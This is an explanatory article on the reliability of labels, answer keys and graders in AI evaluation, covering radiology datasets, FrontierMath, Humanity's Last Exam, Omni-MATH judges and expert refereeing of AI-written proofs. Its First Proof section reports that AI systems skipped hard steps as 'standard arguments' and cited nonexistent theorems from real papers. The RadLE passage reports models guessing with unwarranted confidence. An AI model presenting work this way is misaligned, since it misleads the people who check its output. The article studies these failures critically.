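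Pauling and colleagues then picked out the 86 occasions when at least five of the seven radiologists contradicted the program. The radiologists were right on 76 of them, and in 52 of those 76 the program had missed a fracture.

The figure of 76 out of 86 is weaker evidence about a single radiologist than it seems, because five or more radiologists who agree are much stronger evidence than one. Any mistake they shared with the two radiologists who set the reference standard would also have counted as correct. More important, nobody had trained the program on brittle bones, which look unusual after repeated breaks and healing. In a study of ordinary children, the same product had reached an AUROC of 0.954. A hospital that relied on that figure to let the program overrule its radiologists would have been wrong to do so for these 48 patients.

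### Radiology's Last Exam

General-purpose chatbots have improved quickly at this kind of work. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans and asked for the single most specific diagnosis, with half a point for a partly correct answer. In the first results, from September 2025, four board-certified radiologists averaged 83%, four trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. By November, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro had passed the trainees, scoring 51% through the web interface and averaging 57% over three runs with more computation, according to the same group's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

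RadLE 2.0, released in 2026, has 200 cases and a new scoring rule. Readers rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". A correct answer given with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer given with equal confidence loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that human experts scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000. The best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758, but Gemini 3 Pro came close to the experts on raw accuracy.

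Two readers with the same accuracy can get very different scores because of the scoring rule. Each case is worth up to 10 points. A reader who gets 60% of the cases right and is fully confident every time gains 1,200 points and loses 800, which leaves 400. Another reader who gets the same 60% right with the same confidence, but says "I don't know" on half of the remaining cases, finishes with 800. According to the researchers, several models would have scored much higher if they had guessed less, which means their calibration was poor.

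RadLE's choice of cases limits what it can measure. For the first version, two radiologists admitted a case only if they thought the image alone gave one unambiguous diagnosis. This makes the answers more trustworthy, but it also excludes scans on which radiologists can't see the answer. A model that could see it, as PANDA apparently can on some pancreas scans, would get no credit. On diagnoses that a good radiologist can make, radiologists were still ahead of chatbots in 2026, though by much less than a year earlier. The group plans to add new models as they come out.

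### Copying labels out of reports

Software, rather than a panel, labels much of the training data for these systems by extracting the labels from reports radiologists have already written. Majkowska and colleagues did this for more than half a million X-rays. Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *Who labels best?*, compared extraction methods on 2,923 reports of CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Each report had 14 fields to copy into a table, such as the clot's location and severity. Eight radiologists extracted the fields by hand. A rule-based program accepted only wording that matched a fixed template, and 22 language models processed the reports directly. A hybrid system applied the rules first and sent only the fields they could not handle to a language model.

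| Labeler | F1 | Share of fields correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.81 | 98.5% |
| Radiologists | 0.92 | 99.5% |
| Best language models alone | 0.98 | 99.5% |
| Rules plus a language model (median) | 0.99 | 99.8% |

The hybrid system's near-perfect score is partly circular. Whenever the rules found an exact match, Fink and colleagues treated the result as correct, and the hybrid system gave the same result. It could lose points only on the 769 fields, out of almost 41,000, that the rules had failed to read and two radiologists had then checked. An audit of 400 accepted fields found no errors by the rules, but with a sample of that size the true error rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or about 300 fields, which is more than the roughly 200 on which the radiologists differed from the reference standard.

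The language models working alone are a fairer comparison, because nobody used their output to set the reference standard. The best of them beat the radiologists on F1 and tied with them on the share of fields correct. The work is clerical, so human mistakes in copying thousands of entries would be unsurprising. The eight radiologists took almost 33 hours in total, while the hybrid system took about one hour.

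The labelers in this study all worked from radiologists' reports, without looking at the scans. If the original radiologist missed a clot, the label will be wrong even if it matches the report exactly, and an image model trained on it will learn the mistake. Language models can remove errors made in copying findings from the reports into such training data, but not errors the radiologists made in reading the scans.

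### What doctors do with a model's prediction

A doctor who sees the model's answer before choosing a label could, in principle, do better than either alone. *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018) reports that ophthalmologists graded retinal photographs more accurately when they saw the model's scores for each grade. In one example, the panel's grade was moderate disease, but two of the three ophthalmologists working without help saw no disease. The model also scored no disease highest but gave some weight to moderate, and all three ophthalmologists who saw its scores graded the photograph moderate.

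Pauling and colleagues had a similar result with the brittle-bone X-rays, even though their program was less accurate than the radiologists. The radiologists' accuracy rose from 83.4% to 90.7% when they could see the program's markings. Without them, they had tended to see fractures that weren't there. When they withdrew a fracture finding on an image the program had left unmarked, they were right about 80% of the time. Some of the gain could come from practice, since every radiologist read the images without the program before reading them with it.

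A larger experiment on chest X-rays found no such gain on average. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), professional radiologists estimated the probability of various findings, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The reference standard again came from a panel of other radiologists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than about two-thirds of the participants, so most of them could have improved by copying it. Yet seeing its predictions did not raise their average accuracy, while seeing the clinical history did.

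The average concealed that the predictions helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes the radiologists made when combining the AI's estimate with their own. They gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent of what they had seen themselves.

The second mistake, counting the same evidence twice, is easy to make. Suppose a finding has a 50% chance of being present before anyone looks at the image, and the radiologist and the AI each arrive at 80%. If they relied on separate evidence, the two estimates together would justify about 94%. If both relied on the same faint shadow, the AI's estimate adds nothing, and a radiologist who goes up to 94% instead of staying at 80% is overconfident.

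Agarwal and colleagues then calculated how a hospital should divide the reading between radiologists and AI, given that radiologists make these mistakes. The best arrangement they found sent most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction.

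## Expert-written answer keys that models showed to be wrong

Tests in mathematics and science usually rely on an *answer key*, the stored answers that a program treats as correct when it marks responses. Typically one expert writes a question and its answer, and others review them. Anyone with enough skill and time can work out the answer again, so when a model's answer differs from the key, people can often find out which is wrong. In several audits published in 2026, the key was often wrong in such cases.

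### The audit of FrontierMath

In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced a test of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems. The research group Epoch AI built it with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors and Fields medalists. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects that a program can check and a solver has less than a 1% chance of guessing. Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem for errors and ambiguity, and a second review of a random sample found that about 1 in 20 needed correcting. At the time, no model solved more than 2% of the problems.

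More errors came to light as models improved. Epoch AI fixed three problems in January 2026, according to the change log of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. One problem in Tier 4, the hardest group, had a faulty grading program. When Epoch regraded old solutions, it found that GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 had solved it. Another Tier 4 problem and a public sample problem had mistakes in their wording. Several models had been correctly answering the sample problem as written, while the key presumably held the answer to the problem the author had meant to pose.

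Epoch then used AI to help review the whole set. On May 11, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid, and promised corrected scores after "a thorough human review". It released version 2 on June 12, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the counts:

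| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

A third of 350 is about 117, but Epoch ended up correcting or removing 147, so some of the errors must have been found after the May notice.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". A commentary, *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, mentions lost minus signs, answers off by one and correct solutions copied wrongly into the checking code, but cites no source. Such slips would be consistent with the fact that Epoch repaired 135 of the 147 problems. Even a small slip is enough to make a key useless, because the program gives no credit for a nearly correct answer.

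The reviewers in 2024 probably missed so many errors because they were checking someone else's solutions. A reader who follows an argument step by step can easily accept a small slip in it. Someone who solves the problem without seeing the key is much more likely to notice that the answers differ. Solving a problem this way takes a specialist hours or days, but a model can do it repeatedly at modest cost.

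### How much the scores moved

Unlike on yes/no questions, a wrong answer on FrontierMath almost never matches a wrong key, because two wrong answers are unlikely to be the same large number. If a fraction *h* of the keys are right, and the model solves a fraction *a* of the problems, its expected score is about

S = a × h

In Tiers 1–3, *h* was about 0.573, so even a perfect model would have scored only about 57%. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% against the old keys, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Dividing 0.50 by 0.573 gives a true accuracy of about 87%. By that estimate, faulty problems account for about 43 of the 50 points the model lost, and its own mistakes for only about 7. The 87% is probably too high, because it assumes that the faulty problems were no harder than the others and that the model got no credit on any of them, though it may sometimes have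 guessed what the author meant.

After the corrections, Epoch AI found that all models scored higher and ranked in a similar order. Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. As with noisy yes/no labels, faulty answer keys that affect all models alike shrink the gaps between scores but keep the order.

Some of the increase probably came from differences between the two runs rather than from the corrections. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, lists GPT-5.5 at about 35.4% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one. Epoch kept 48 Tier 4 problems private in the old version and 41 in the new one, so GPT-5.5 answered about 17 correctly before and 29 or 30 after. Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems. Even if GPT-5.5 had solved all 12 and kept every earlier success, it would only just have reached 29.

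OpenAI funded FrontierMath and can see most of the problems and solutions, so its models could have learned the answers. But if they had memorized the old keys, correcting those keys would have lowered their scores.

### How a difficulty filter collects wrong keys

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. Its organizers wanted questions that AI could not answer, so contributors had to show that leading models got a question wrong before submitting it. Reviewers then rated the questions but did not have to verify an answer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

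A filter that keeps a question only if a model's answer differs from the key will keep almost every question whose key is wrong. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and give 50 of them a wrong key. If the model can solve 80% of the questions, it matches the key on 760 of the 950 with correct keys, and the filter removes those. On the other 50, the model contradicts the key if it answers correctly or makes a different mistake from the expert's. If it does so on all 50, the filter leaves 190 questions with correct keys and 50 with wrong ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%.

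The concentration depends on how good the model is:

| Share of questions the model can solve | Sound questions kept | Wrong keys kept | Wrong keys among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 95% | about 48 | 50 | 51% |

In general, if a fraction *e* of the original keys are wrong and the model can solve a fraction *a* of the questions, the share of wrong keys among the questions kept is e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a)). Requiring several models to fail raises this share, because each additional model removes more sound questions and hardly any with wrong keys. The organizers could still use the filter if a new expert solved every question it kept, which in the 80% case would mean checking 240 questions instead of 1,000.

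This effect can't explain the errors in FrontierMath. Filtering out the 2% of problems that models solved would have raised a 5% error rate only to about 5.1%.

### Checking Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions with human experts and its own tools. It found that peer-reviewed evidence directly contradicted 29% of the answers (±3.7 percentage points). FutureHouse blamed the errors on the incentive to write questions that models would fail, which had encouraged trick questions. One question was which noble gas made up the smallest share of terrestrial matter in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of oganesson have ever been made, that chemists predict it would be a solid, and that published figures for noble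 gases in the Earth leave it out.

An answer that conflicts with some published evidence is not always wrong. Scale AI, one of the organizations behind the exam, ran its own review of the biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. The two audits' results therefore differ partly because they used different standards for flagging an answer.

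In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts first judged each question, its answer and the explanation. Several models also attempted each question eight times, which showed the reviewers where the models' answers differed sharply from the key. In-house experts then made the decision and passed 668 questions unchanged. Where a flaw looked repairable, two teams of experts separately proposed corrections, and further experts settled on a final version. Models could suggest repairs but not approve them. The experts revised 1,143 questions and could not establish whether the other 689 were valid with the evidence and expertise available.

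The 1,143 include questions with a faulty explanation but a correct answer, and those faults don't affect scores. Zhai and colleagues therefore also tested models on only the questions whose wording or answer they had changed, leaving out questions with images:

| Model | All questions, before → after | Changed questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 19.0% → 48.9% |
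| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 20.0% → 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 14.4% → 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% → 38.8% | 14.2% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% → 38.2% | 14.2% → 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 7.9% → 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% → 29.0% | 8.3% → 43.1% |

GPT-5.2 gained about 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points overall, which implies that the changed questions made up about 26% of the text-only set. Most of the other models' gains imply nearly the same share.

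As with FrontierMath, the overall ranking stayed the same, but on the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first. The flaws had therefore lowered its score more than the scores of its closest rivals.

The models still got about half of the changed questions wrong after the repairs, which is some evidence that the experts had not simply copied the models' answers into the key. It also means that a model can be right to reject the stored answer and still give a wrong answer itself.

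Some of the corrections depend on how the question is interpreted. One concerned speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The contributor asked how often drafts would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The contributor's answer was less than 100%, because computer chips calculate the two sets of probabilities in slightly different ways. The experts changed it to exactly 100%, because the two sets are identical in theory. Specifying whether the question was about real hardware or an ideal algorithm might have avoided the dispute.

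Reviewers could also settle disputes more easily in some fields than in others. Among the questions that had not passed the first check, they judged 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of the biology and medicine answers to be wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they mostly could not decide whether the answers were right.

### Errors by the automatic judge

Even when the answer key is correct, a judge has to decide whether a model's answer is equivalent to the one in the key. For complicated mathematical answers, the judge is often another language model. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) examined both the questions and the judges of Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems collected from the web.

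A mathematician read every problem twice, edited 647 of them and tagged 247 as unsuitable for marking against a single stored answer. Some of the tagged problems required a proof or an estimate, and others referred to a missing picture. One asked for the perimeter of "the figure shown" without showing a figure. GPT-5 pointed out that it needed the figure, and the judge marked it wrong because the key was 23. GPT-5 replied this way to 28 of the 61 problems that had originally come with a picture. Ballon and colleagues confirmed that the information was missing each time, but one judge marked all 28 replies wrong and the other marked 27 wrong.

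Ballon and colleagues then compared the two judges, Omni-Judge (a small model trained to mark this test) and GPT-5 mini (a stronger general-purpose model), on the remaining 4,181 problems. They disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, or about 8%. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and traced 14 to faults in the test itself, including 11 wrong or incomplete keys. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal. In one case, the key was a sum of *n* terms, and GPT-5 gave n(n + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. The two are equal for every *n*, but Omni-Judge rejected the answer because it looked different.

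These errors changed the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place when GPT-5 mini did the marking. On the hardest quarter of the problems, the two judges' scores for one model differed by 12 points, while GPT-5's overall score was nearly the same with either judge. A judge that misreads unfamiliar expressions penalizes some models more than others, perhaps because the models write their answers in different forms.

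Even a better judge can mark a correct answer wrong when the key is wrong. In one problem, solvers had to find all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which m² + n² is divisible by mn − 1. The key listed four pairs, but 9 and 2 also work, since 81 + 4 = 85 is divisible by 18 − 1 = 17. GPT-5 gave a general condition that covers every solution. GPT-5 mini, which had been told to treat the key as correct, marked GPT-5's answer wrong. Omni-Judge marked it right, but for the wrong reasons.

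Ballon and colleagues did not check all the keys, so nobody knows how many are wrong. The 11 in 100 came from answers on which the judges disagreed, so it can't be used as the error rate for the whole test.

### What a wrong key implies about experts

A wrong answer key shows that the expert who wrote it and the reviewers who approved it made a mistake, but another expert might well have found the right answer. The audits of FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam did not compare the models with new experts working on the same problems under the same conditions. People also helped confirm the corrections in both audits. Once a model has proposed a different answer, a mathematician can often check the step where the two solutions differ, which is much less work than solving the problem alone. The audits are therefore better evidence that models can find experts' mistakes than that experts could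 not have avoided them.

An answer key is suspect when several strong models reject it. Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models from three companies on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). Of the 69 disputed keys, 63 were wrong, and the models' shared answer was correct in 61 cases.

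An audit that starts from disagreements between models and the answer key will miss any mistake they share. One question in Humanity's Last Exam was about how long a single-dose glass ampule of medicine remains usable after being opened in a sterile environment, and the keyed answer was one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert concluded that the one-hour limit applies to vials and that an ampule should be used immediately. FutureHouse suspected that the error came from a misleading presentation slide online, and noted that AI research tools often give the same wrong answer. If all the models had learned from that slide, their agreement with the key would have made the question look sound.

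Epoch AI announced a benchmark auditing initiative in *The Epoch Brief* that October (Stewart, 2026). For a newer test of 68 mathematical problems, it replaced answer keys with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. This removes the stored answer as a source of error, but someone still has to translate each problem into Lean correctly. Fifty of the translations came from a Google project. Epoch had AI write the other 18 and warned that they might contain errors. If a translation is wrong, a model can correctly prove the statement as written without solving the intended problem.

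## Mathematicians grading proofs written by AI

Many mathematical problems require a proof, and a stored answer is little help in grading one because two correct proofs of the same theorem may have almost nothing in common. The grader has to decide whether each step in the whole argument follows from the ones before it, since one false step can invalidate pages of correct work.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests at Google of automatic grading for both short answers and full proofs. An automatic grader that compared short final answers with a key agreed with human experts on 98.9% of 800 answers. When models sorted 1,000 full proofs into four grades without a reference solution, the best model matched the experts' grade only 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

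A correct final answer can rest on a faulty argument, so somebody has to read the proof. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) found that requiring a valid proof as well as the right answer lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%.

### The Open Proof Corpus

The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs that six AI models wrote for 1,010 problems, mostly from high-school competitions. Thirteen judges marked the proofs correct or incorrect, and passed 43%. All the judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it.

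About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. Dekoninck and colleagues used this figure to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. If each judge errs on a fraction *p* of the proofs, and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

Multiplying out gives 2p² − 2p + 0.096 = 0, so *p* is about 5%. (The other solution, 95%, would mean that the judges were nearly always wrong.)

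This estimate is probably too low, because two judges who overlook the same mistake agree with each other. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. If both are wrong on a fraction *c* of the proofs, and each has the same error rate, then the 9.6% disagreement equals 2(p − c), and

p = 0.048 + c

If the judges' errors are independent, both judges are wrong on only about 0.3% of the proofs. If both are wrong on 2%, each judge's error rate is 6.8%, and if both are wrong on 5%, it is 9.8%. The agreement rate is 90.4% in all three cases, so we can't use it to determine which one is true.

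Two judges grading the same proof are likely to have missed some of the same errors. The judge who coordinated the grading reviewed the disagreements and found that most came from errors that one judge had overlooked, rather than from unclear instructions. When an error is subtle enough for one judge to miss, another is more likely to miss it too. After the first several hundred proofs, the judges also saw a list of possible problems with each proof, written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Both judges saw the same list, so if it left out an error, both could miss it. Dekoninck and colleagues found no significant change in the judges' agreement with o4-mini's own verdicts after the lists were introduced. That is reassuring about the model's influence on the verdicts, but the lists could still have made two judges more likely to miss the same errors.

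If the judges' mistakes are mostly overlooked errors, the label "correct" is also less trustworthy than "incorrect". In the extreme case, judges never reject a valid proof and overlook errors independently of each other. For judges to pass 43% of the proofs and disagree on 9.6%, each would have to miss the errors in about 8% of the flawed proofs. About 12% of the proofs that a judge passed would then be wrong, even though the judge would mislabel only about 5% of all proofs.

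### GPT-5 as a judge

Dekoninck and colleagues then had models judge 292 of the proofs. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the human label 89.3% of the time with one attempt and 90.8% with a majority vote over five attempts. Human judges agreed with each other 90.4% of the time, so the researchers concluded that the best models judge proofs about as well as people do.

If the labels are 95% accurate, a judge who never made a mistake would score only about 95% against them. GPT-5's score of 90.8% was therefore about four points below a perfect judge's score, though it was about nine points below 100%. If GPT-5's errors are independent of the errors in the labels, a score of 90.8% on yes/no labels implies a true accuracy of about 95%, the same as the estimate for a human judge. Because the sample has only 292 proofs, the score is uncertain by about three points either way.

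But the conclusion depends on those errors being independent. If shared oversights had brought the judges' true error rate close to 10%, a perfect judge would have scored only about 90%. GPT-5's score would then suggest that it was repeating some of the judges' mistakes. Most models were worse at judging their own proofs than other models' proofs, so a model that makes a mistake in a proof often seems to miss it again when judging that proof.

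Surprisingly, access to the official solution did not improve GPT-5's grading accuracy with one attempt, which was 89.3% without the solution and 89.0% with it. An official solution shows one way to prove the theorem, but a grader still has to find the flaw in a different argument.

The labels were accurate enough to be useful for training. With majority voting, a small open model improved from 71% to 88% after training on them. Some of that gain may have come from learning the judges' habits, since the same group had also labeled the test proofs.

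### Automatic graders that look better on average

Luong and colleagues also built IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems on which human experts mark each proof from 0 to 7. Their automatic grader, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, received a reference solution and marking guidelines along with each proof. Across 14 public models, its average marks correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Across 170 of Google's internal systems, the correlation was 0.87.

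These figures look much better than the 54% on single proofs, partly because this grader had a reference solution and guidelines, and partly because averaging reduces random error. If a grader is typically off by 2 marks on each proof, in either direction, its average over 30 proofs will typically be off by less than 0.4 marks (2/√30). Such a grader could rank models well and still often misjudge whether a given proof is correct.

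Correlation also doesn't measure how generous a grader is. A grader that gave every proof one mark too many would still correlate perfectly with the experts. *QEDBench* (2026) found that the AI judges gave university-level proofs higher marks than human experts did, and Claude Opus 4.5's average was up to 0.18 higher.

Google's grader sometimes missed errors in the overall logic of a proof and sometimes marked down correct solutions for being unconventional. A reference solution can make the second mistake more likely. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) used an AI judge to compare AI-written proofs with those of Thomas Heath, the English translator of Euclid. Two propositions concerned only square numbers, but Heath's proof also covered cubes. The judge marked three AI proofs as missing a case. Two experts overruled it because the proofs did everything the propositions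 required. The experts confirmed 26 other errors, so they were not simply lenient.

Luong and colleagues recommend using their grader alongside human experts, and they used human marks for all their main results.

### First Proof

Research mathematics lacks the official solutions and experienced markers that competitions have, and a grader may need years of specialist knowledge just to understand the question. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI on research problems that the people who posed them have solved but not yet published.

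In the first round, in February 2026, anyone could submit solutions. The organizers found some of them nearly impossible to check, according to Moskowitz, in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*. For the second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran four AI systems on ten new problems themselves and recruited 30 expert referees, three for each problem. They replaced the systems' names with random animal names and gave each solution to two or three referees, who met at Harvard for two days in June. An editorial board then turned the referees' recommendations into one decision for each of the 39 solutions. (One system failed to produce a solution to one problem.)

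| Grade | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only stylistic objections | 5 |
| Minor revisions | Errors that are easy to correct, or correct mathematics with poor writing or citations | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that would take significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy that is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution received one of the top two grades. The editors' summaries describe few splits between referees, and none in which one referee passed a solution that another rejected. When referees differed, they mostly agreed about what was in the proof but disagreed about how much it mattered. For example, two referees thought a solution in computability theory was correct, but one called it flawless and the other wanted clearer wording.

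A harder case concerned matroids, structures that generalize independence in algebra. The AI's solution relied on a claim that it wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees believed the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions, and the board rejected it.

In the Open Proof Corpus, by contrast, most disagreements came from overlooked errors. First Proof's referees were specialists with more time for each solution, so they probably overlooked less. But they also worked together and could ask one another to clarify mathematical points, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement between people working independently.

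Whether a solution passed depended on whether it needed minor or major revisions. Telling these apart was partly a matter of prediction, because the organizers told referees to ask whether a mathematician in the field could fix the problem so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* attributes the uncertainty in the best system's score, six or seven out of ten, to solutions near this boundary. Abouzaid and colleagues also point to a technical failure that left this system without a solution to one problem.

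Two graders can give the same proof opposite labels without either making a mistake if they follow different marking policies, such as the two in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026). Its olympiad policy treats leaving out a nontrivial argument as a substantial error, even when the intended strategy is clear. Under its policy for First Proof problems, the same gap can be minor if the solution states the missing claim and gives a coherent way to prove it that nobody has shown to fail.

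Referees also had to decide how complete a solution needed to be. One problem asked for which values of a probability *p* a certain inequality always holds. The human proof covered all *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. One AI system proved the inequality for *p* = 1/*k* and for most values of the form 2/*k*, where *k* is a whole number, and found counterexamples for almost all *p* above 1/3. Neither solution settled every value, and all three referees recommended minor revisions for the AI's.

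### Why the proofs were hard to check

The AI systems often explained routine steps in detail but skipped the hardest ones. In some solutions, they dismissed the central difficulty with a reference to "standard arguments", and in others they cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. In one extreme case, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem almost equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to a paper by the problem's author, but the paper contains no such theorem. All three referees noticed this, but someone who checked only a sample of the steps could have judged the proof favorably.

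Other mistakes were subtler. In a problem about random processes, the same system used a result that holds "almost everywhere" as if it held everywhere. The problem was difficult because of the exceptions, and the editors noted that a non-expert would have trouble finding the error.

Correct proofs could also be slow to check. Moskowitz reports that some were so strange or clumsy that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, said a main finding of the round was "how hard it is to check these solutions". His colleague Lauren Williams told Scientific American that grading an AI-generated solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

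Thirty referees spent two days grading 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro generated its ten solutions for $117 in total. Even at modest rates of pay for the referees, checking one of its solutions would have cost far more than generating it.

### The autumn round

The systems had improved considerably by the third round, in October 2026. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil, an academic system that combines several companies' models, solved nine of ten new problems for $1,888. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven by itself for $36. Each of the ten problems was solved correctly by at least one system.

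Thirty experts again refereed the solutions, but this time they gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. In June, a recommendation of minor revisions could have meant a mathematical gap or a missing citation, so a label taken from that grade did not distinguish between them. The separate scores often differed for the same solution. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, but the referees found adequate citations in only four of its ten solutions. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition.

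The organizers also introduced negative scores for wrong answers, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they were unsure. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution needed at least 0.5 to count as correct. Anthropic's system Siege withheld solutions to five problems and solved three of the five it attempted. Withholding a doubtful proof also saves the referees' time, because grading each proof takes more than a day of expert work.

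First Proof's referees could consult a human solution to every problem, but nobody had one for the open problems that OpenAI's model attempted that month. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes the release of 372 results, 63% of which were full solutions. At First Proof's rate, refereeing all 372 would take more than 550 expert-days, even if no proof exceeded the 12 pages First Proof allowed in June.

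OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one sign error invalidated a construction that all three used. A referee who missed the error in one paper could easily have missed it in the others.

### Letting a computer check the proof

A proof checker such as Lean can do most of this reading, once someone has formalized the argument in Lean's language. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows, by fixed logical rules, from the axioms and from results it has already accepted. It rejects a proof that appeals to "standard arguments" instead of giving the steps.

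Formal proof checking can find errors that human referees missed. In 2014, Thomas Hales and his colleagues completed a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture in the proof checkers HOL Light and Isabelle. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Hales's original proof, announced in 1998, combined hundreds of pages of argument with long computer calculations, and its referees could not check all of it. While working on the formal version, he and his colleagues published a list of errors in the original. The journal had, in effect, labeled those arguments correct by publishing them. The formal proof confirmed that the conjecture is true despite these errors.

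Proof checkers can also label data for AI training and testing. A model can write thousands of formal proofs, and Lean can label each one without an expert's help. Those labels don't have a human judge's 5% error rate, so a model can keep learning from them after it surpasses the judges. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports the first results of Epoch AI's Lean-based test. All 68 problems were still open, so no answer key could exist. GPT-6 Astra proved or disproved 3% of them with a budget of $300 per problem, and the other four systems solved none.

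If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is a theorem, but a rejection doesn't show that the statement is false. The idea behind the proof may even be sound but badly translated into Lean. This made formal proofs a poor measure of what models could do in 2025. Dekoninck and colleagues found that the best specialized Lean model solved less than 19% of a set of university competition problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved about 83% of those it was tested on in ordinary mathematical prose.

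Models have become much better at formalization since then. In September 2026, OpenAI released its AI agents' proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Jiang and colleagues report that producing it took 88 hours and formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17. Of the 372 results that OpenAI released in October, 42% came with complete Lean proofs.

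### Checking what the theorem says

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The rule (a − b) + b = a therefore fails when a = 2 and b = 3, because the left side equals 3. Someone who overlooks this convention can write a formal statement that differs from the one they intended. A worse mistake is to include contradictory assumptions. If a translation into Lean accidentally requires a number to be both even and odd, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, because anything follows from a contradiction.

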